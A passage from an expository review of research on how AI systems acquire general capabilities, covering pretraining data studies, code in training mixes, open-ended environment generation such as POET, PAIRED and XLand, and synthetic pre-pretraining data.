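*Eliciting In-Context Learning in Vision-Language Models for Videos* (2023) points out that all three properties are also abundant in video. Chan and colleagues add that designers of RL environments generally make every situation equally common, which may remove something useful. However, the form of learning they studied was very simple: copying the right label, which is very different from working through a new kind of problem.

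### What models take from documents when they reason

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) studied which training documents a model draws on when it answers a question. They used two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion weights, and a sample of 5 million documents from the models' pretraining data. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line through two points.

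The direct test would be to remove a document, retrain the model and see how the answer changes, which is far too expensive to repeat 5 million times. Ruis and colleagues estimated the effect with an influence function:

I(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

The formula estimates how the model's answer would shift if the document had slightly more weight in training. L is the model's error on document x, and f measures how well the model with weights θ predicts the answer. The symbol ∇ gives the direction in which L and f each change fastest as the weights move, and H describes the curvature of the loss.

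The 500 most influential documents contained the answers to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero, and the influential documents tended to show a method instead. For each of the 20 slope questions, the larger model's top 100 documents included at least one that showed how to calculate a slope, either as a formula or as computer code. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that used different numbers.

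This suggests that the models learned methods from text and applied them to new cases. It is weaker evidence that they learned anything broader, because a document's influence on one type of problem mostly did not predict its influence on another. The sample also covered only a small part of the training data, so it could have missed influential documents that contained the mathematical answers. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found documents in their sample that contained steps of the answer, and those documents were not among the most influential.

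### Adding and removing kinds of text

If breadth produces generality, adding one kind of text should improve abilities in other areas. Researchers have tested this mostly with computer code, which is easy to separate from other writing.

For *To Code, or Not to Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) trained 64 models of up to 2.8 billion weights. In one series, each model saw 200 billion tokens, with the proportion of code ranging from none to all. The model with 25% code did best on reasoning in ordinary language, scoring 3.4% higher than the model with none. But it scored 3.4% lower on knowledge of the world, and the model with 75% code scored 31% lower. In another experiment, training on half code and half text, then mainly on text, raised reasoning scores by 8.2% over training on text alone.

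The model trained only on code had the narrowest data. It scored 86% lower on world knowledge than the model trained without code, but only 18.3% lower on reasoning. A model can hardly answer questions about facts that its training text never mentions, while code evidently contains some of what reasoning tests require. However, these models were small and had limited reasoning ability to lose, and guessing alone gives a substantial score on many reasoning tests.

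Other studies also found that code helps. *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023) reports gains on most reasoning tasks, including many unrelated to programming. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), replacing up to half the text with Python code did not hurt performance on language tasks and greatly improved models' ability to track a changing situation. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025), which pooled results from existing models, estimates that the best share of code for language reasoning is 15 to 25%.

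Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, dispute the usual explanation. They divided a corpus of 10 trillion tokens into seven domains, separating pure programs from pages that mix code with explanation. They then replaced only the pure programs with more of everything else. The model trained with pure code scored on average 14.38% lower on mathematics than the one trained without it. Their scores were nearly equal on school problems, but the model trained with pure code scored 47% lower on Olympiad problems.

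Zhao and colleagues suggest that earlier studies credited code with benefits that came from material mixing code with other text. Aryabumi and colleagues counted web formatting languages such as HTML as code, though these files contain a lot of ordinary prose. When Zhao and colleagues kept the amount of mathematics constant but included more clear, step-by-step worked solutions, mathematics scores rose by 17.56% on average. This fits Ruis and colleagues' finding that models draw on documents that demonstrate methods.

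If code makes up a fifth of a fixed amount of training data, removing it also gives every other subject 25% more tokens. That includes mathematics, so part of the apparent harm from code may come from having less mathematics data. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) introduces a design that avoids this problem by adding code while keeping the amount of language fixed.

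The order of training can also matter. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a model trained on code and then on mathematics solved 21.9% of a set of school problems, compared with 20.5% for a model trained on mathematics alone and 17.6% for one trained on the same code and mathematics mixed together.

Zhao and colleagues also removed the mathematics. Including it had raised competitive programming scores by 37% on one test and 11% on another, but lowered the score on a test of code reasoning by 17%. When the total amount of training is fixed, broadening it with a new subject can help one distant ability and hurt another.

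Two further experiments changed the kind of text but not the subjects it covered. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) reports that adding reasoning examples to pretraining helped more when the examples were more diverse and of higher quality. In *REER-PT* (2026), researchers added explanations of the reasoning to a 23-billion-token portion of a corpus of about 523 billion tokens. A small model trained on the result improved in knowledge, general reasoning and science, but the explanations added to programs seemed to disrupt the structure of the code.

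Together, these experiments support the claim that text on one subject helps with another when the two share methods. They don't show that broader text makes a model more general overall, and the benefit for general reasoning is often only a few per cent. None of them trained a large modern model on text with most subjects removed, which would be the decisive test.

### Small models trained on narrow text

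Small models can learn to write fluently from narrow text, but this doesn't show that general capabilities can be learned without breadth. For *TinyStories* (2023), Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li trained models on short stories that used only words a typical three- or four-year-old understands. Models with fewer than 10 million weights, over a hundred times smaller than GPT-2, wrote fluent and consistent stories several paragraphs long. However, they could only write stories, and their training data was written entirely by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had themselves been trained on broad text.

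Microsoft applied a similar idea to more useful skills with its phi models. Suriya Gunasekar and colleagues describe the first in *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023). It had 1.3 billion weights and was trained on about 7 billion tokens. GPT-3.5 wrote about a billion of those tokens as textbooks and exercises. The researchers selected the rest from code on the web, using a filter trained on GPT-4's judgements of quality. The model solved 50.6% of the problems in a standard programming test, a strong result for its size.

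A larger model, itself trained on a broad range of human text, had therefore written or helped to choose nearly everything these small models learned from. The results show that a narrow corpus can pass on a skill very efficiently, but not that the skill could have arisen without broad training data earlier in the chain. A student model can still outperform its teacher on some tasks. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a later model that beat GPT-4o on some science and mathematics tests, even though GPT-4o had generated much of its training data.

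### Learning without consequences

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton object in their essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that human text cannot take AI far enough. They argue that agents should learn mainly from their own actions and the results. They suggest that a model trained only on writing from 300 years ago might have reasoned about a physical problem using Newton's mechanics. People got beyond Newton by making predictions, running experiments and finding out where they were wrong.

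In pretraining, the model's prediction is an action that has no effect on the next state, because the text continues with whatever the author wrote. The model therefore never has to continue from its own mistakes, and training never tests whether its plans would have worked.

Defenders of text can reply that people often record the consequences of their actions. A programmer posts a fix, someone else replies that it broke another part of the program, and the programmer posts a better one. A model can learn from such exchanges what tends to go wrong, though the errors are other people's and may not resemble its own.

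A stronger reply is that developers can add experience later, after pretraining on text has made the initial successes that RL needs possible. Gan and Isola conclude that once pretraining is strong enough, later training becomes so easy that even random guessing works. Silver and Sutton's objection is therefore much weaker against starting with text than against training on text alone.

### When human data runs out

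The supply of text is also limited. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes shortages of quantity, quality and coverage. Its author thinks that limits on quantity and quality are already reducing the gains from larger pretraining runs.

The quality problem gets worse near human level. Developers have improved their data by discarding poor pages, paying experts for demonstrations and building exercises from software that people wrote. These methods all rely on skill that people already have. Once a model is better than the best experts, there is no better human work to collect, so developers or their models have to create better data.

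Forethought's author expects this to slow progress without stopping it. A difficult problem can be easier to set and check than to solve, so RL can already produce solutions better than any human example. Developers can also let a model think about a question for a long time, then train its successor to give the improved answer quickly. These replies are persuasive about AI progress, but both rely on data that models generate, so they imply that human text alone would not be enough.

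### Uneven abilities

Gaps in training text help explain why language models are much better at some things than others. Text contains plenty of finished work but fewer records of how people produced it. A company's files may include thousands of financial spreadsheets but nothing about what an analyst tried first or the order in which they built one. Forethought cites reports that OpenAI paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. It also notes that code is abundant, while examples of good judgement about which research to pursue are scarce.

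Forethought argues that today's systems understand the transformer because they trained on many tutorials, forum answers and programs that use it in different ways, and that the original paper alone would not have been enough. If models need that much material on every subject, some of what looks like general capability in text-trained models is just very wide coverage in the training data.

The evidence on in-context learning shows that coverage isn't the whole explanation, because Chan and colleagues' networks could handle characters that were not in their training data when given four examples of each. But mastering a new field takes much more generality than using a new label. When AI systems invent their own techniques, there will be no collection of human writing about them. Forethought expects that models will have to write a varied collection themselves or become much better at learning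 from a few examples, and that either would take time and computing power that today's research doesn't need to spend.

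## The view that environments must keep producing new problems

A world in which the system acts could supply harder problems if human text stops doing so. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) argued in *Reward is enough* that a single rich world might be sufficient. They hypothesised that the abilities people associate with intelligence all serve to maximise reward, and that even a simple reward can produce them if the environment is complex enough to require them.

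"Reward Is Enough" gives the example of a squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger. In a real forest, it has to recognise good nuts, handle them, plan where to bury them, remember the places and mislead other squirrels about them. Nobody needs to train each ability separately. Even a reward of one point per round pebble could eventually require an agent to understand tides, persuade people to help or found a pebble-collecting company.

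On this view, a single environment can produce generality. An animal meets a new tree every day and may face injury or drought, so it has to apply old experience to new situations. Silver and colleagues add, in a version of Ngo's capacity argument, that no agent could store in advance everything it would need for a life in either the Arctic or Africa, so a successful agent has to be able to learn.

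Silver and colleagues don't think the details of the environment matter much, because human brains develop sophisticated abilities in any culture. In Ngo's terms, they expect easy paths. But the human example is weak evidence about artificial environments, because all human cultures share the same natural world and include other people, and all human brains share an evolutionary history. Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need, and they accept that learning would fail in some artificial environments. In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) rejects the hypothesis more broadly, arguing that reward maximisation cannot explain abilities such as language and generalisation.

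### Why a fixed world runs out of lessons

In *Towards Truly Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, Parker-Holder (2022) accepts the hypothesis for the sake of argument, but says that nobody yet has a powerful enough agent or a complex enough environment, or even a definition of either. An agent soon learns all it can from a simple environment, but may struggle to learn anything in a very complex one.

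The thesis therefore proposes starting with simple problems and making them harder automatically as the agent improves. But if a person has fixed the range of problems, the agent still stops improving once it can solve them all. Parker-Holder concludes that the system needs an unlimited capacity to produce new and interesting things, which researchers call open-endedness.

As a guide to what such a system should achieve, Parker-Holder uses a measure of intelligence from the researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter:

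Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment μ that a computer could run and whose total reward is limited. V is the reward that agent π expects to collect in μ, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ, so each extra bit halves an environment's weight. A perfect chess player does well in one of these environments and may do badly in nearly all the others. Nobody can compute K in general, so the formula defines a goal but isn't a usable test.

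### What counts as open-ended

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness from the point of view of an observer. A system produces a series of things, such as game strategies or aircraft designs, and the observer tries to predict later ones from earlier ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting item T after seeing the first t items, and let E stand for the average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

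Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

Learnability: for every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

Novelty means that if the observer stops learning at any point, something harder to predict will always come later. Learnability means that seeing more of the series always helps the observer predict later items.

A television showing random static fails the test. The observer can learn how often each shade appears, but after that the static never becomes harder to predict, so it lacks novelty. If someone keeps switching the television to a new, arbitrary pattern of noise, each switch may surprise the observer, but seeing earlier patterns doesn't help the observer predict the next one, so the series is not learnable.

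Training on a game also stops being open-ended once the program has mastered it. A program that learns noughts and crosses soon finds a strategy that never loses. If the items are the strategies it produces during training, they stop changing at that point, and an observer can predict all the later ones. Go takes far longer to exhaust. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, as open-ended while it trained, because people could learn from its strategies and it kept finding new ones that beat human players. They allow a system to be open-ended for a limited time, so AlphaGo can qualify even though Go must eventually run out of new strategies.

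Whether something is novel and learnable also depends on the observer. A mouse would find a series of new aircraft designs novel but could not learn from them. An engineering student could learn from them, while an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace might find nothing new in them.

AlphaGo shows that a system can be open-ended without being general. It kept surprising experts, but only at Go. So for an endless supply of problems to select for general capabilities, the problems must also come from a wide enough space.

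### Obstacle courses that evolve with their walkers

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, built a program that invents problems while it learns to solve them. The problems are two-dimensional obstacle courses with gaps, stumps, stairs and rough ground. A small neural network controls a two-legged walker on each course. POET begins with one flat course and one untrained walker, then repeats three steps:

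1. It makes new courses by randomly changing the settings of courses whose walkers already do well, for example by making the stumps taller. It keeps a new course only if a walker scores between 50 and 300 on it, which excludes courses that are too hard or too easy, and it gives priority to unusual ones. When the collection is full, the oldest courses go.
2. Each walker practises on its own course.
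3. At intervals, POET tries walkers on each other's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, it takes over.

Wang and colleagues took three difficult courses that POET had generated and solved, and trained new walkers directly on them with the same learning method. Solving a course requires reaching the end with a score of at least 230, but the best scores from five attempts at each were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. Walkers lost 100 points for falling, so the new walkers had learned to stop in front of an obstacle and stand still. This is the kind of nearby local minimum that Ngo described, and POET had avoided getting stuck in it.

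POET's success depended on more than a gradual increase in difficulty. Wang and colleagues also trained walkers on courses that became steadily more like a chosen target course, using as much computation as POET had used to reach that target. This often worked for the easiest class of target but failed for the two harder classes.

Moving walkers between courses helped POET find better solutions. In one run, the walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle along in a crouch. POET copied it to a course with small stumps, where the copy kept tripping until it learned to stand up. POET then moved the upright walker back to the flat course, where it scored 349, compared with 309 for the crouching walker after the same amount of training. When the researchers switched off these moves, POET solved none of the hardest class of courses.

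These results are good evidence that a varied set of problems can lead to solutions that direct training misses. They are weaker evidence about generality, because POET produces a collection of specialists, each trained for its own course. POET also varies only a few features of the terrain, and Hughes and colleagues point out that it will run out of new problems once its walkers can cross every terrain those features allow. *Enhanced POET* (2020), a follow-up, acknowledges that the original had difficulty balancing creativity with optimisation.

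### Choosing levels by regret

POET relies on score limits that people chose by hand. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, introduced a method called PAIRED that finds the right difficulty automatically. It trains three networks together. A designer builds mazes by placing walls, a start and a goal. The protagonist, which is the agent the developers want to train, attempts each maze, and so does a second agent called the antagonist. The designer's reward is the protagonist's regret:

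regret = U(antagonist) − U(protagonist)

U is an agent's score in that maze. The antagonist also learns to increase the regret, while the protagonist learns to reduce it. Suppose faster solutions score higher and the two agents currently get these scores:

| Maze | Antagonist | Protagonist | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| One wall to walk round | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
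| Long winding route | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Goal completely walled in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A designer rewarded only when the protagonist fails could wall in the goal every time, and the protagonist would learn nothing. A designer rewarded for regret gets no reward for an impossible maze. It gets the most for the maze with a single wall, which is the easiest one the protagonist cannot yet solve. Once the protagonist also scores 0.85 on that maze, the regret falls to zero, and the designer's best choice becomes the maze with the winding route. The mazes therefore get harder as the protagonist improves.

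True regret would compare the protagonist with the best possible player, but PAIRED compares it only with the antagonist. The designer therefore gets no reward for a solvable maze that neither agent can solve, just as it gets none for an impossible one. As a result, the method can miss useful problems that are too hard for both agents.

Dennis and colleagues tested the protagonist on human-designed mazes that it had not seen in training. It solved Labyrinth in 40% of attempts and Maze in 18%. Agents trained against a designer rewarded only for making them fail solved 10% and 0% respectively, and agents trained on randomly placed walls solved neither. Choosing levels well helped, although the protagonist still failed most of the time. The test mazes also had the same controls and kinds of object as the training mazes. PAIRED improves the choice of levels within a space that a developer has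 defined, but it does not enlarge that space.

### Opponents as a source of problems

Opponents can also supply new problems, because each side's progress changes what the other has to do. Researchers call the resulting sequence an autocurriculum. AlphaZero's self-play is an example, but its players had nothing to build with. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI had two teams play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world with boxes, ramps and walls.

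Each team had one to three members. At each step, the hiders gained a point if all of them were out of sight and lost a point otherwise. The seekers received the opposite reward. They could not move for the first 40% of a game, which gave the hiders time to prepare. Agents could move objects and lock them in place, but received no reward for doing so.

At first, the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to lock boxes together as shelters. After another 75 million, the seekers began using ramps to jump into the shelters. After 10 million more, the hiders learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before building their shelters.

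The researchers expected this to be the last strategy. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along while standing on a box they were holding. The hiders responded by locking every box before building their shelter.

Baker and colleagues found that fewer of these strategies appeared when they varied the layout of the world less. The agents therefore needed varied surroundings as well as opponents to develop the whole sequence.

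The skills transferred only a little. Baker and colleagues gave the trained agents five new tests with the same kinds of object and compared them with agents starting from scratch and agents trained to seek out unfamiliar situations. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on three tests, such as locking boxes in a particular order. They were slightly worse than the novelty-seeking agents at keeping count of hidden objects. They also learned to build a shelter around an object a little more slowly than agents starting from scratch, although hiders had been building shelters for most of their training. The researchers suspect that the networks had learned skills in a tangled form that was hard to reuse.

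They also acknowledge that the game probably has no further strategies to offer beyond these six. Earlier that year, Wang and colleagues had made the general point that the environment itself also has to change. Agents competing at a fixed task, such as pushing each other off a pedestal, will not learn to write poetry or invent mathematics, however long they compete.

### XLand

DeepMind combined changing worlds, changing goals and other players in a system called XLand, which Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, describe. They write a task as

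x = (w, (g₁, …, gₙ), (π₂, …, πₙ))

Here w is a three-dimensional world with its own layout and objects, g₁ to gₙ are the goals of the n players, and π₂ to πₙ are the ways the other players behave. A program builds the goals from simple relations such as being near, seeing or holding something. For example, a player might meet its goal either by holding a purple sphere while near a yellow one or by seeing an opponent who is not holding the yellow one. The agent receives its own goal as an input, but it doesn't see the other players' goals or its own reward.

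Most randomly chosen tasks are too easy or too hard to teach the agent much, so XLand filters them. It runs ten trial games on each task and accepts the task if the agent rarely scores highly, usually does better than a player that moves at random, and could not succeed by moving at random. The filter's settings change as training continues. The best agents also help train the next generation and serve as its opponents. Removing only the filter reduced performance on the agent's weaker tasks by about 65%.

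The final agent scored on every held-out test task that a human could complete. The few tasks it never scored on were impossible, such as making an opponent pick something up. The range is impressive, but an agent could score by reaching its goal for a single moment of a two-minute game. On a smaller set of games designed by people, the final agent achieved at least 65% of the best possible score.

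The designed games included capture the flag and hide-and-seek, neither of which the agent had played in training. But it had played games in which its goal was to see another player who was pursuing a different goal, so hide-and-seek was a new combination of familiar parts.

Every training world with an upper floor had a ramp leading to it, but for one test the researchers built a world without a ramp. The agent threw objects about until a slab landed against the upper floor, used a gadget to freeze the slab in place, and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues say that the agent may have been searching for a hidden ramp, or may have learned to move objects around when stuck. Either way, it made use of a lucky result, though a single episode does not show how reliably it could do so.

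In Zhang and colleagues' terms, XLand mostly scales tasks, because layouts and goals change while the controls, gadgets and physics stay the same. New opponents are a partial exception, because their behaviour changes what happens after the agent acts. XLand's variety is also limited. According to Hughes and colleagues, its later agent, AdA, stopped producing much that was new after about a month of training.

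### Tasks and worlds that models generate

A program that varies problems at random can produce endless variations that nobody would care about, such as a million floors that differ only in shade. Hughes and colleagues argue that language models can help because they have learned from human writing what people find interesting. A system called OMNI uses a language model to choose interesting tasks for an agent to practise. Another system, Voyager, uses a language model to propose tasks in the game Minecraft and write programs that carry them out. It saves the working programs in a library of skills, without changing the model's weights.

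A more recent system generates the goals themselves. In *Habitats* (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, 2026), a language model writes small programs that each define a reward, and the system trains an agent on each one. It then scores every agent under every reward. The system keeps a reward only if the agent trained on it scores higher under that reward than all the other agents and beats random behaviour. In a second role, called the planner, the language model examines the whole table of scores and suggests what sort of behaviour to try next.

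The researchers ran Habitats in a simple card game and three simulations of physical movement. Its final agents were 1.8 times as diverse as those from a version without the planner. They then fixed ten new goals in the card game and trained a controller to switch between 15 of the existing agents. After 10,000 practice games, the controller generally did better than agents trained from scratch on each goal for 20,000 games. The invented goals had therefore produced reusable skills. But only the rewards evolved, and the rules of each environment stayed fixed.

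Learned world models could also vary the world. A world model is a network that predicts what an agent will observe after each action, so it can serve as a simulator that nobody had to program. Hughes and colleagues cite Genie, a world model from Google DeepMind, and suggest that such models could eventually supply far larger and more realistic sets of tasks than existing simulators do. Google DeepMind has since built Genie 3, which generates worlds that a user can explore in real time, and has placed SIMA 2, an agent that plays video games, in some of them.

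The quality of a generated world is limited by the data used to train the world model. If that data doesn't show how a particular machine works, an agent that practises on the generated version of the machine may learn something false. Parker-Holder proposes that agents actively collect new experience to improve the world model. That would expand the space of problems, but it would again require a real environment to learn from.

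### How far the skills carried

None of the agents trained entirely in simulators demonstrated useful skills outside them. PAIRED's protagonist handled new instances of a familiar task. XLand's agent also handled new tasks under mostly familiar rules, which makes it the most general of these agents. It came closest to facing a new set of rules in the world without a ramp.

The same limit appears in a more natural setting. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained agents to find food and avoid predators in ForageWorld, a simulated landscape with a new layout in every game. The agents explored widely, then returned to places they remembered, and their networks' internal activity contained information about their future positions. Silver and colleagues expected a simple reward to produce abilities of this kind. But Simmons-Edler and colleagues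 tested the agents on new landscapes from the same simulator, and they note that many RL methods struggle to generalise beyond their training tasks.

A likely reason is that a simulator contains only what its designers put in. XLand can recombine spheres, pyramids and ramps in a vast number of ways, but no combination teaches an agent about contracts or cell biology. Text already covers such subjects, so nobody had to build a simulator for each one. Users can also describe almost any task to a finished language model, whereas XLand's agent could only receive goals built from a fixed list of relations. Even SIMA 2 is built on Gemini, Google's language model, so its abilities cannot be credited to simulated worlds alone.

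The networks trained in simulators were often tiny, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair. The standard hide-and-seek agent had 1.6 million weights, about a thousandth as many as GPT-2. Nobody has trained a network the size of a modern language model from scratch on an endlessly growing set of simulated worlds, so the experiments don't show how general such an agent would become.

### The proponents' reply

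Hughes and colleagues accept that the open-ended systems built so far are narrow and that models trained on text are general. They treat open-endedness and generality as separate properties and argue that superhuman intelligence needs both. By their definition, a model trained on a fixed collection of text is not open-ended, because an observer who had learned everything in the collection would eventually find nothing new in the model's output. They concede that this is less clear for a model that keeps receiving new inputs and is later retrained.

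In their view, more text would not easily solve the problem, because text rarely records how people make discoveries. Like Silver and Sutton, they think a system has to test its own ideas to go beyond human knowledge. They predicted in 2024 that gains from passive data alone would soon level off.

Developers have not tested that prediction cleanly, because they now add RL to pretraining. But one of Barber and Denain's interviewees described a task mix that supports part of the argument. It keeps giving the model problems it can learn from, as XLand's filter did automatically, though people still do much of the work of inventing the environments.

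FunSearch, a DeepMind system, comes closer to the combination Hughes and colleagues want. A language model proposes variations on computer programs, an automatic test scores them, and the best become the starting point for new variations. FunSearch has produced new results in mathematics, but it needs a reliable test, and Hughes and colleagues say that extending the method to a more general setting is an open problem. They also warn that open-ended systems would be unpredictable by design and therefore hard to guide.

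Hughes and colleagues describe human culture as an open-ended process in which people continually invent things and learn from earlier inventions. Language models train on the text this process has produced. The success of these models supports the idea that open-ended processes create the material for general intelligence, but it also means that a learner can acquire much of the benefit without going through the process. The case for endlessly changing environments is therefore strongest for discoveries that people have not yet made, and weaker for the general skills that their writing already demonstrates.

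## The view that simple artificial worlds can be enough

The simulators described so far include something from reality, such as gravity, walls or predators. On the fourth view, general skills could come from data that resembles nothing in the world, provided that predicting it takes the right kind of computation. Chan and colleagues' experiments make this plausible. Their networks learned to pick up new labels from characters that had no meaning, and whether they did so depended on the statistics of the data. A computer can also produce such data easily and without limit, which would ease the shortage of human text.

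### Automata between order and chaos

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each either 0 or 1. At every step, each cell takes a new value that depends only on its own current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations, and a rule gives an output for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Under Rule 90, for example, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its neighbours is 1. Some rules soon make the whole row uniform, some produce repeating patterns, and some produce patterns that look random. A few produce complex structures, and one of these, Rule 110, can carry out any computation given a suitable starting row.

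Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, trained separate copies of GPT-2, each on patterns from a single rule. They then froze each network and trained only new input and output layers for other tasks. In an easy reasoning task, the networks had to predict how coloured squares would change, and in a harder one the shapes also turned and moved. The networks also had to predict moves in strong players' chess games and the best moves in Nim, a game of taking objects from heaps.

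Networks trained on more complex patterns generally did better. The correlation between complexity and performance was 0.73 for easy reasoning, 0.39 for hard reasoning, 0.44 for chess and 0.63 for Nim. Networks trained on some chaotic rules did poorly on hard reasoning and chess, so the researchers concluded that the best training data is hard to predict but still has structure. They conjecture that exposure to complexity may be all that intelligence requires.

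The results support a much weaker claim. Squaring the correlations shows that a straight-line relationship accounts for only about 15% of the variation in hard reasoning and 19% in chess. Most networks became nearly perfect on the reasoning tasks with enough practice, so the researchers compared how quickly they reached 80% accuracy. The automata therefore made these tasks faster to learn. Everything specific to chess came from the human games used to train the new layers.

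Networks trained on complex rules also attended to earlier rows when predicting the next one, even though the current row is enough to work it out. Zhang, Patel and colleagues suspect that this use of history is what helped on other tasks. When the researchers shuffled the rows, the networks learned the easy reasoning task much more slowly, so complex-looking rows were not enough without an orderly sequence.

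### Random programs and the ideal predictor

Each of those networks saw a single rule. The opposite extreme is to train one network on the output of every possible program, which would approximate a theoretical ideal called Solomonoff induction. The ideal predictor considers all programs that could have produced the data so far and gives short ones more weight:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over every program p whose output begins with x

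Here ℓ(p) is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves a program's weight, as in Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. As more data arrives, programs that predicted different data drop out. If the shortest program for the true source has K bits, the predictor's total expected squared error is at most K ln 2, however long the data continues. For K = 1,000 this bound is about 693, so the errors must eventually become negligible.

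Nobody can compute M, because there are infinitely many programs and some never stop. But we can easily sample from an approximation by running random programs for a limited time. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) did this in *Learning Universal Predictors*, using a programming language with seven instructions. They ran each program for up to 1,000 steps and trained networks to predict its output of up to 256 symbols. In theory, a large enough network trained perfectly on enough of these samples would converge on the ideal predictor for programs within those limits.

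Larger networks predicted the programs' output better. The researchers then tested whether what the networks had learned carried over to 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, and found what they describe as a small increase in accuracy for transformers.

Grau-Moya and colleagues identify a likely reason. A random program could print the works of Shakespeare, but the chance of drawing one that does is negligible. Random programs mostly produce patterns nobody needs, unlike human text, which is full of the tasks people care about. The researchers prove that developers can make interesting programs more common without losing the theoretical guarantee, but someone still has to decide which programs are interesting.

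Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, show how much this matters for a network that falls slightly short of the ideal. Let w be the weight that training gives to an environment and η the network's average shortfall in bits. Up to constant factors, the total error in that environment can be as large as

log₂(1/w) + η/w

The ideal predictor has only the first term. If η is 0.01 and the environment has a weight of one in a million, the first term is about 20 and the second is 10,000. But the extra error, averaged over all environments in proportion to their weights, is only of the order of η. A network can therefore be close to ideal on average and still fail badly in a rare environment. This is a worst case, and real networks may do better, but it means that including every possible world in training guarantees little about performance in the particular worlds people live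 and work in. Li and Teng take this as a reason to generate extra data for important tasks that are rare in training.

### Automata and brackets before language

A more modest proposal is to use artificial data as a warm-up before ordinary pretraining. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, used grids of 12 by 12 cells, each with one of ten values. For every sequence, they drew a new rule in the form of a small neural network with random weights. Memorising old sequences therefore helped little, and the model had to infer each hidden rule from the earlier grids in the same sequence.

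After 164 million tokens of this, the models moved on to web text, mathematics or code. Their perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, ended up about 4 to 6% lower than that of models without the warm-up. A warm-up on 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text helped less. Gains on reasoning tests were mostly modest. For instance, accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 36.6% to 37.9% with 32 attempts per problem.

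Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, reproduced one of these results and got a 5.4% improvement. They then drew the initial random numbers that represent each token from a much narrower range. This change alone improved the model without the warm-up by 9.0%, and the automata no longer made any difference. Lee and colleagues had concluded that the benefit didn't come only from a better starting point, but their check used a different initialisation.

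When Stern and colleagues gave every method the same amount of computation, no warm-up on artificial data beat using all of it on text, even when they had only 100 million tokens of text and had to repeat them. The warm-up did help when it was added to a fixed 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but the benefit had disappeared by a billion tokens. Artificial data may therefore be useful when text is very scarce, which is not the case for frontier developers.

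Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*. Their main warm-up used strings of many types of brackets, in which every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket later in the string. They trained models of up to 7 billion weights on up to 100 billion tokens. Models with 3 billion weights gained an average of 1.3 points across ten tests of general ability, and the largest model gained 0.6.

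Earlier researchers had suggested that brackets teach something like grammar, since sentences also contain phrases within phrases. But warming up on brackets didn't consistently improve the models' judgements of grammar. The models became better at repeating a list of nouns from earlier in a passage, and they gained most on tests whose answers depend on the preceding text. A warm-up on cellular automata, which also requires finding the right earlier position, worked about as well as brackets. Another warm-up, which required only removing duplicates from a list, lowered the average score by 7.2 points. The helpful warm-ups probably taught the models to look back at earlier text, a skill much like the one Chan and colleagues found.

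The two sets of results are not fully reconciled. Yamaguchi and colleagues used larger models and focused on test scores, while Stern and colleagues mainly measured how well models predicted text. Yamaguchi and colleagues also used the same initialisation throughout, so a better one might remove their gains too. Either way, the benefit is small compared with that of ordinary text.

### Games that improve mathematics

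Games have produced much larger gains, but in models already pretrained on a large amount of text. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models by having them play against themselves at noughts and crosses, a very simple form of poker and a negotiation game, with rewards only for the result. Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion weights, improved from an average of 34.0% to 44.5% across eight tests of mathematics and other reasoning, although the game training included none of them. Training on poker alone brought it to 43.4%, so most of the gain did not require several games.

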